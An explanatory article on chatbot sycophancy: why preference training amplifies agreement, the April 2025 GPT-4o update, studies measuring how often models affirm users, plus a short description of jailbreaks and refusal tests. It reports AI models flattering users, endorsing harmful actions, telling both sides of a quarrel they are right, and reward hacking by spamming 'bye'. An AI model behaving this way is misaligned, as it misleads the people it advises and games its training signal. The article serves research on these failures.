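# Harms from a chatbot's ordinary conversational style

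## Ordinary conversational style and rare failures

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary prose. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, praise their ideas and answer distress with sympathy, partly because developers tune the models on people's ratings of replies. Researchers now ask whether this conversational style harms people who meet it day after day, and whether developers' safety tests can detect such harm.

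### One quarrel and three replies

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, who forgot her birthday dinner. The woman called her sister selfish in front of their parents, her sister left in tears, and neither has phoned the other since. The woman asks the chatbot which of them was right.

An affirming reply might be, "You were hurt and you stood up for yourself. She needed to hear it." A neutral reply might be, "That sounds like a painful evening for everyone. What would you like to happen now?" A challenging reply might be, "Of course it hurt to be forgotten. But you insulted her in front of your parents, and that is probably why she left. You could apologise for that part without pretending the dinner didn't matter."

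All three replies are polite and express some sympathy, but they differ in what they endorse. Validation means telling users that their feelings, views or actions are understandable or right. The challenging reply validates only the woman's hurt, while the affirming reply also validates what she did about it. Flattery is praise of users or their work, as when a chatbot tells the woman that she shows rare emotional insight. Emotional mirroring means matching the user's mood and emotional language, such as answering an indignant message about the sister with indignation. Relationship-seeking behaviour invites a social bond, such as when the chatbot writes that it has been worried about her, shares a "memory" of its own, or promises that it will always be there to listen.

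These habits often occur together, but a chatbot can show one without the other. It can tell the woman that she did nothing wrong in a curt, mechanical reply, or warmly tell her to apologise.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts or sound judgment warrant. Until recently, most researchers measured it on factual claims, for example by checking whether a model agrees with a user who says that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) argued in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that this misses the more consequential kind. They use the term social sycophancy for unwarranted affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you". A factual measure would count this reply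 as disagreement, even though it takes the user's side. A tester also can't look up whether the reply was correct.

Validation is often warranted. If the woman had apologised the next morning and then asked whether that was the decent thing to do, "yes" would be affirming and true. Someone who has left a violent partner and doubts the decision gains nothing from a chatbot that looks for the other side of the story. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that endorsing users' actions in reply to general requests for advice may not always be harmful.

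The cases are hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude pushed back where needed, held its position under challenge, spoke frankly and gave praise "proportional to the merit of ideas". That standard is sensible, but merit depends on facts, and in a quarrel the chatbot has only one party's account. Anthropic therefore objects to overconfident verdicts in themselves. Its examples include agreeing, on a one-sided account, that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them (manipulating them into doubting their own memory or judgment), and telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow with no plan "sounds like the right call". By this standard, the affirming reply to the woman is sycophantic even if the sister was at fault, because the message doesn't justify so much confidence.

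"Neutral" replies avoid this problem less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read them as implicit approval. The woman in the example could easily have read her reply that way, because she asked who was right, described an insult, and got an answer that didn't address it.

### Jailbreaks and refusal tests

Conventional safety testers look for rare failures, which are uncommon, clearly prohibited outputs, so none of the three replies would concern them. In a typical rare failure, a user asks for instructions for making a nerve agent, and the model refuses. The user keeps trying, presenting the request as a scene in a novel or an exercise for a government laboratory, until the model complies. Prompts like these, written to get past a model's trained refusals, are called jailbreaks.

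Developers look for these failures with two related methods. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers, trying disguised requests, false credentials, odd encodings and persistence, and they record what works so that the developer can block it. In a refusal test, which is more routine, the tester submits a fixed list of requests that the developer's rules prohibit, and a human or a second model grades each output as allowed or prohibited. If 3 outputs in 10,000 break the rules, the failure rate is 0.03%, which the developer can compare with the previous model's rate. Some attacks stretch over many messages, but testers still judge them by whether a prohibited output appeared.

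Judging a chatbot's response to one prompt at a time is a good way to test for failures that can do harm in a single output. Working instructions for a weapon, for example, are dangerous the first time anyone obtains them.

Counting failures fits the quarrel poorly. Any grader would correctly mark the affirming reply as allowed, since no reasonable rule forbids telling a person that she stood up for herself. Ten thousand such replies to different quarrels would add nothing to the failure count. If they do harm, the harm builds up in ways that don't show up in the count. It may build up in one person, as when the woman comes back five evenings in a row, hears each time that she was right, and puts off the phone call until it is very hard to make. It may also build up across many people, each of whom becomes slightly less ready to apologise, without any single case that anyone would call an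 incident.

Even with better grading, a transcript alone cannot establish harm, because harm is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and a transcript holds only the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the users would have asked instead. A woman may lose something by asking a chatbot instead of a blunt friend, but she may lose nothing if she would otherwise have asked nobody, or a friend who always takes her side. Cheng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to look beyond isolated model behaviour to the social settings in which people use these systems.

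It doesn't follow that ordinary behaviour is harmful. A test can be blind to something that isn't there.

### Two questions, and the terms for answering them

Evidence on whether chatbots' ordinary behaviour harms typical users in typical conversations does not settle whether safety evaluations give that behaviour too little weight, which is a question of priorities. Someone could accept that everyday agreement does a little harm and still want evaluators to spend most of their effort on weapons, where a single failure might kill many people. A person who doubts that the harm is significant could also complain that developers measure it too rarely to know.

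In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former US consumer-protection officials collected press and research reports of financial and medical harm, emotional dependence, delusional thinking, self-harm and other problems. These reports are a reason to investigate, but they cannot give a rate of harm because nobody compiles the conversations after which nothing went wrong. Their questions to AI companies are more useful here. The officials sought empirical evidence by asking whether the companies had assessed how excessive agreement affects the general population as well as vulnerable users, and whether they had run controlled experiments comparing short single sessions with longer use in which the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. They also asked which measures of sycophancy the companies applied before releasing a model, which bears on the companies' priorities.

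Surveys alone cannot supply that evidence. If heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. A randomised trial separates these explanations. Researchers randomly assign participants to different conditions, such as a sycophantic chatbot or, for the comparison group (the control group), a less agreeable one, and compare the groups afterwards. With enough participants, random assignment evens out existing differences between the groups, so a gap too large to be luck must come from the condition.

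The effect a trial measures depends on what its control group received. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Because there was no neutral group, the results show the difference between affirmation and challenge, but not how much of it came from the affirming model moving people one way and how much from the challenging model moving them the other. A trial that compares a chatbot with no chatbot instead measures the effect of using one at all.

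Researchers often express the size of a gap as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose people rate their willingness to apologise from 1 to 7, with an average of 5.0 in the control group, 4.7 in the affirmed group, and a standard deviation of 1.5. The size of *d* is then 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the affirmed group falls below the control group's average, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect, and nobody could spot that difference by watching individuals.

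For outcomes that a person either has or lacks, the number needed to harm is easier to grasp. It is the number of people who must be exposed for one more to have the bad outcome. If 3 in 100 exposed people develop a problem, compared with 2 in 100 people in the control group, the number needed to harm is 100. A null result, in which a trial finds no clear difference, may mean that there is no effect or that the trial was too small or too short to detect one.

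### How many people use chatbots, and for what

A small effect matters more when it reaches more people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

National surveys show that chatbot use is high, but their estimates differ. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in Elon University's *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults surveyed in May had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Three months of growth can hardly explain why this weekly figure is higher than Pew's figure for any use. Differences in wording and in who answered seem likelier. For Britain, Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, cite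 an Ipsos survey for the BBC in which 58% of the public had used a large language model and 35% did so at least weekly.

Estimates of how many people bring their personal lives to a chatbot vary even more, from a tenth of adults to a third. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 10% of US adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% for finding information. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in five adults under 30 turns to them for emotional support or advice. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), also from Elon, reports that 27% of adult internet users employ AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, but this includes people who chat for amusement, the most common purpose in the group. Only 38% of the group had asked for advice on personal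 matters such as relationships or life choices. That is about 10% of adult internet users, similar to Pew's figure for emotional support or advice.

British figures show the same pattern. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 31% of those who use chatbots at least weekly do so for personal and emotional support. Weekly users make up 35% of the public, so this is roughly 11% of adults. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, found that 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. One in ten is a fair working figure for the share of adults in both countries who regularly use chatbots this way, and more have tried it.

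Reported figures are higher for young people. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers have "serious conversations" with AI instead of with people, and nearly half of adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from it. The relationship advice figure comes from *Singles in America*, a survey by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, so it may not hold for young adults in general.

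Counting conversations instead of people makes seeking personal guidance look much less common. Anthropic took a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found that about 6% of the remaining 639,000 sought personal guidance. Of those, 12% concerned relationships, which is less than 1% of the 639,000. Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public, but a small share of conversations is compatible with a much larger share of people, because many people occasionally ask a chatbot about their lives and ask far more often about other things.

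Some users have noticed the style. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 55% of the personal users it surveyed agreed that AI validates their feelings, and 35% said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much.

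## How training on human preferences rewards agreement

Developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of chatbot replies. If raters even slightly prefer replies that take the user's side, training can make the chatbot take the user's side habitually. The mathematics of this effect is fairly clear, but it is less clear how much of the agreeable style it explains, and newer data have weakened the simplest version of this explanation.

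### From paired comparisons to a trained chatbot

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It usually starts from a model that has learned to imitate good replies written by people or other models, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

The developer first collects preference data. The starting model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. For example, a rater might compare the affirming and challenging replies to the message about the forgotten birthday dinner. Many raters are paid crowdworkers, and some are ordinary users. The developer records which reply the rater picked but not the reason.

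The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give every reply a single number, its reward. Differences in reward should reproduce the raters' choices, usually through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies. If the rewards are equal, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A's reward is higher by 0.5, the chance is 62%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Accuracy, tact and flattery all affect the same reward, to the extent that they influenced the raters' choices.

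In the last step the chatbot writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Left unchecked, this tends to produce strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The algorithm tries to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

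The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β is the optimisation strength. A larger β makes the penalty lighter, so training moves the chatbot further to increase its reward. Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N replies and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N sampling, and increasing N strengthens the optimisation, as increasing β does.

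### What raters preferred

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined human preference data for signs that raters favor agreement. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or more assertive. A statistical model using only those features predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices in pairs it was not trained on, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

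Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters preferred, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies, all else being equal.

The same team then wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. A persuasive reply endorsing the misconception outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each endorsing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the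 misconceptions got harder.

Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. For example, best-of-N sampling reduced how often a model repeated a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet, while reinforcement learning increased it. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must also contribute.

Claude 2 is now several generations old. The most recent check, by researchers at Meta, is *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). It examined three preference datasets, including the Anthropic one, and separated warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. A language model graded each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in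 which the more validating reply won, minus the share in which the less validating reply won.

| Dataset | Winner more validating | Equal | Winner less validating | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF (crowdworkers acting as users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to an open website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
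| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for validation is weak, and it often appears where validation is right, as when a user states a true fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that preference training plays no part in flattery.

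The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral and interpersonal claims is large, and it is the one closest to the sisters' quarrel. Even when a dataset rewards validation because the claims in it are mostly valid, training on it can teach a model to agree in general. The team graded existing data without training a chatbot on it, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### How optimisation enlarges a small lean

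A weak preference in the data can still produce a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They start from a known solution to the optimisation problem above. If the algorithm finds the best possible trade-off, each reply's new probability is

new probability = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

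Suppose a user states a false belief, and 30% of the starting model's replies agree with it while 70% correct it. Every agreeing reply earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means that raters prefer agreement 62% of the time. Optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β), where β is the strength of optimisation. At strength 1, this multiplies the odds by 1.65, from 30 to 70 to about 49 to 70, and the share of replies that agree rises to 41%. At strength 4, it multiplies the original odds by 7.39, to about 222 to 70, and the share rises to 76%. The raters have the same mild preference in both cases, but at the higher strength the chatbot agrees with the false belief more often (76%) than the raters preferred agreement (62%).

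The general result is a theorem about covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise together. For any measurable behaviour,

change in the behaviour = Cov(behaviour, e^(β × reward)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the starting model's replies. Sycophancy increases exactly when agreeing replies tend to carry the larger weights. For a behaviour that a reply either shows or doesn't, the covariance includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the starting share. Optimisation therefore has little to work with if the starting model almost never agrees with the falsehood. With a starting share of 1% in the example, strength 1 raises it only to 1.6%, and strength 4 to 7%.

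When optimisation is gentle, the direction of change depends on something simpler, the mean reward gap. This is the average reward of agreeing replies minus the average reward of correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace it back to the raters with what they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. Take pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply, and average the log-odds that raters choose agreement:

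B = average of log[P(agreement preferred) / P(correction preferred)]

In the example, B is 0.5, the same as the reward gap. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the mean reward gap is positive if and only if B is positive. If the formula describes them imperfectly, B has to exceed a margin that depends on the size of the error.

B can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement, because log-odds give lopsided contests more weight. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are subtle and beat a correction 62% of the time, while the tenth is so blatant that it wins once in 200. Raters still choose agreement in 56% of comparisons, but B is about −0.08, so the average reward slightly favours correction. Even so, optimisation of strength 1 raises the agreeing share from 30% to about 39%, because it removes most of the blatant replies and makes the subtle ones more common.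 B is a reliable guide only when optimisation is very gentle.

The team tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". For each prompt, the team generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with three public reward models. Agreeing replies received the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As the theory predicts, increasing N in best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

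So on most of the prompts the reward favoured correction. The measured share is also uncertain, because the team used different instructions to produce the two sets of replies, and the agreeing ones may have scored well for their encouraging tone rather than for agreeing. The reward models were small by commercial standards, and the prompts were factual questions, not requests for personal advice. A reward model can learn that muscle doesn't turn into fat, but it has no comparable way to learn who was right about the birthday dinner. The tilt towards agreement could therefore be stronger in personal advice, but these tests didn't measure that.

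Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias may come from raters who wrote the prompt themselves, since they may share its mistaken belief and will then tend to choose the reply that agrees. They conjecture that training on such ratings makes systems more sycophantic than training on ratings by independent people. The high Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with this, since visitors there judge answers to their own messages, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The team also derived a penalty on agreement that would, in theory, cancel the amplification.

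### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally gave the best-known demonstration of this. In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished rolling out an update to the model on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the training. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and weights each one. The April update changed how the model used memory, fresher data and user feedback. Its changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which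 had been holding sycophancy in check".

Some invented numbers show how a new signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.5 higher than corrections. If the primary signal carries 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal carries the rest, correction wins by 0.14. If the primary signal's share drops to 60% and the scores stay the same, agreement wins by 0.02, and optimisation starts to favour agreement.

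The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, showed no worrying behaviour. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked the new version. Users of this version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back each day, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

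OpenAI reports that some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Employees gave the newspaper a stronger account, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language, and that the team opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, the testers' concerns were impressions, while the measured results were favourable. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy and did not yet incorporate the company's research on mirroring and emotional reliance. The company released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

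Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI found that besides flattering users, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours. It restored a version from late March that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic, so users went back to a milder form of the problem.

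OpenAI released several changes together and presented its explanation as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs signal did alone. But a thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most agreement.

Other developers have had similar problems with approval signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on training chatbots for a public product, describes a model that predicted when users would give a thumbs-up. Its scores correlated well with those of the team's main reward model. But users often gave their thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. The team concluded that training directly on this signal would encourage sycophancy, so they used the model only to help rank candidate replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*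 (2025), developers trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions. In the version that gave those reactions the most weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because messages like "bye, sending love!" had often earned them before. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a quirk of the signal without giving better answers.

### Training for a warm style

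Agreement can also increase without any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether a friendlier style changes what a model tells people. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models, GPT-4o and four smaller ones, to imitate the rewritten replies, using supervised fine-tuning with no raters or reward model.

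The team compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these task averages.)

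The gap between the warm and original models varied with what the user disclosed. It widened to 11.9 points when the message also expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 when a wrong belief came with an emotion. Anger and happiness on their own made no clear difference. The gap narrowed to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

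Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to style, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be cold and concise. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Warm replies were shorter on average, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, produced the same effect, but more weakly and less consistently.

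Standard tests would have shown almost none of this. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on benchmarks of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on broad knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.

The experiment doesn't show that every warm chatbot is less accurate. Commercial developers use more elaborate training and can reward accuracy alongside warmth. The experiment's tasks also had checkable answers, unlike most personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the link between warmth and inaccuracy from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to be kind. If so, developers could remove every biased rating and still get some sycophancy when they ask for a friendly style.

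### What a rater of single replies cannot see

A rater comparing two replies about the birthday dinner sees only the woman's account, not what she does next. A user who rates a reply knows more about her own life, but she usually rates the reply before she has acted on it. Cheng and colleagues also found that people give higher ratings to replies that affirm them when the conflict is their own.

A reward model also can't learn about repetition from ratings of single replies. Raters might reasonably prefer the affirming reply on each of the woman's five evenings, but nothing in their ratings would distinguish the fifth reassurance from the first.

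Raters may also be judging a chatbot that has less information about the user than the released version has. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's message. Unwarranted agreement rose in all 14, by an average of 7 percentage points, but by only 0.3 points in one model and 21.4 in another.

Evidence from real use suggests that users can approve of responses that don't serve their longer-term interests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over personal decisions. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs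 received a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some users who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude soon regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

People who leave ratings are not typical users, and some may want to hand over a decision. The team also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user.

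After the rollback, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret the advice they got, but it would help less when they never find out the advice was bad. In the Claude conversations where users acted on false beliefs that Claude endorsed, most kept believing them and expressed no regret, so they would count as satisfied in a survey.

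### Newer training methods

Developers now rely less on human ratings than they did in 2023. According to Sharma, McCain and colleagues, training often includes synthetic examples based on a written statement of how the model should behave, although human feedback is still central. Developers also use language models as judges instead of human raters. Shapira and colleagues see promise in this, because explicit rules need not inherit the raters' biases. But their covariance theorem applies to any reward, including one from an AI judge.

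Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether an AI judge can reintroduce the bias. They had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics still rewarded sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalised replies that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

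The team then trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, with GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes several replies, the judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes the replies that beat the group's average more likely. For each of 20 qualities, one run's rubric emphasised the quality and another's favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% in the runs that emphasised a quality and 36.9% in the runs that favoured its opposite. The gap grew steadily during training. It was positive for all 20 qualities and largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

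These effects are modest, even though the team picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Twenty qualities picked at random had effects in both directions. The rate was already high, at 37.9%, when the judge used a neutral rubric, and emphasising the chosen qualities added only about 2 points. The experiment shows that replacing human raters doesn't automatically remove the problem, but it did not measure how often commercial developers write rubrics like these.

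In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid relying on opinion by rewarding answers that pass a proof checker or a set of software tests. The model then gets no reward for agreeing with a user's mistake. No such test exists for advice about a family quarrel, so training for personal advice still depends on a person's or a model's opinion of what makes a good reply.

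## How often chatbots affirm their users

Training may make chatbots more likely to agree with their users, but only tests of released models can measure how often they do. Published rates range from 9% to more than 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted.

### Eleven models, three sets of prompts

Cheng and colleagues began with a study of chatbots alone, before their experiments on people. Between March and August 2025 they tested 11 models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models that anyone can download, from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The prompts came in three sets:

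- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer for comparison. Nearly all the answers were highly rated Reddit comments, and a few came from professional columnists.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The team picked posts whose top comment said yes.
- 6,560 sentences from an advice forum that mention potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when some documents were sent.

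For the first and third sets, GPT-4o acted as an automated judge. It sorted each reply into one of four groups: open endorsement of the user's action, open non-endorsement, implicit endorsement (such as answering the question without commenting on the action), and neutral. Two human annotators who sorted a sample the same way agreed on only 49% of replies. When the choice was only between open endorsement and open non-endorsement, they agreed on 84%, and the judge matched them well. The team therefore kept those two groups and dropped the rest:

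action endorsement rate = openly endorsing replies / (openly endorsing + openly non-endorsing replies)

On the advice questions, for example, GPT-4o endorsed the user's action 577 times, declined to endorse it 55 times and took no explicit side 2,349 times. Excluding the responses that took no explicit side, its endorsement rate is 577/632, or 91%.

On advice questions, the 11 models affirmed users at an average rate 48% above a human baseline of 39%. On average, they sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases and endorsed the problematic actions in 47%. Endorsement of the problematic actions ranged from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

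### What the percentages count

The paper's abstract puts the overall result as "49% more often than humans". Most readers would take that as a ratio, which would put the models at about 58% on the advice questions. But the gap is in percentage points. The counts for each model, which Cheng and colleagues published in a preprint, give an average endorsement rate of 87%, more than twice the human rate. (The 49 is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47.)

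So the wording understates the gap, but the rate makes affirmation look more common than it was because it excludes replies that took no explicit side. Most replies took none. For the median model, the rate counts only 885 replies to the 3,027 advice questions. The table includes the excluded replies. Its first three columns pool all the models' replies, and the last averages the models' individual rates.

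| Replies | Openly endorsed | Openly did not endorse | Took no explicit side | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, advice questions | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Models, advice questions | 25% | 3% | 72% | 87% |
| Models, problematic actions | 10% | 12% | 77% | 47% |

By this count, the models openly endorsed the advice-seeker's action in a quarter of their replies, about twice as often as humans did. The difference in criticism was much larger. Humans openly withheld endorsement in about one reply in five, and the models in about one in thirty.

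Some of the omitted replies can still do harm, because people often read a neutral answer as approval. When the team also counted implicit endorsements, the models still endorsed users more than humans did.

The human baseline is also unusual, because Reddit voters may reward bluntness and strangers have no friendship to protect. One person in the advice set confessed to an attachment to a younger colleague whose girlfriend was pregnant. A good friend would probably neither call the writer toxic, selfish and deluded, as the human reply did, nor say that keeping a distance "shows your integrity", as Claude did.

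The human baseline for the Reddit posts is 0% because the team chose only posts where Reddit had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A model scores above the humans if it disagrees with Reddit even once. The team also made the models answer only "guilty" or "not guilty", so a model answering at random would side with the poster half the time. A score of 51% could therefore come from a model that favours its user or from one that is simply bad at judging quarrels. Free-form answers gave a slightly higher figure, 56%, and the team reports that the finding holds when crowdworkers supply the human verdicts.

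Some individual verdicts look like favouritism. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top comment explained that parks without bins expect visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o found the poster not at fault and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

### Telling both sides they are right

*ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark from largely the same team, uses a better test by giving models the same conflict twice, once from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. A model guessing at random would clear both parties only a quarter of the time, so chance can't easily explain this result. In the quarrel over the birthday dinner, the woman and her sister could each consult the same chatbot and each be told that she was not in the wrong.

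The *ELEPHANT* benchmark builds on the sociological idea of "face", the self-image a person wants others to accept. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice, lists the benchmark's four dimensions as validation (roughly, comforting the user), indirectness (hedging instead of advising plainly), framing (accepting the user's assumptions) and moral (siding with whoever is asking). Across 11 models, *ELEPHANT* found that chatbots preserved the user's face 45 percentage points more than humans did, both on general advice and on posts describing clear wrongdoing.

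The 45-point figure needs more care than the 48%. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object in *FIGS* that the benchmark counts acknowledging a user's feelings towards its sycophancy score, so it can penalise warranted warmth. The challenging reply to the woman, which began "Of course it hurt to be forgotten" before telling her to apologise, could lose marks for its first sentence on a scale like this. The both-sides test avoids the problem because a model can comfort both sisters without telling each that she did nothing wrong.

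### Real conversations with Claude

Anthropic used a classifier to look for sycophancy in roughly 38,000 real conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, and found it in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic doesn't explain the spirituality figure, and it is hard to say what proportionate pushback against a religious belief would look like.

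Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some of these, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, and in others it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

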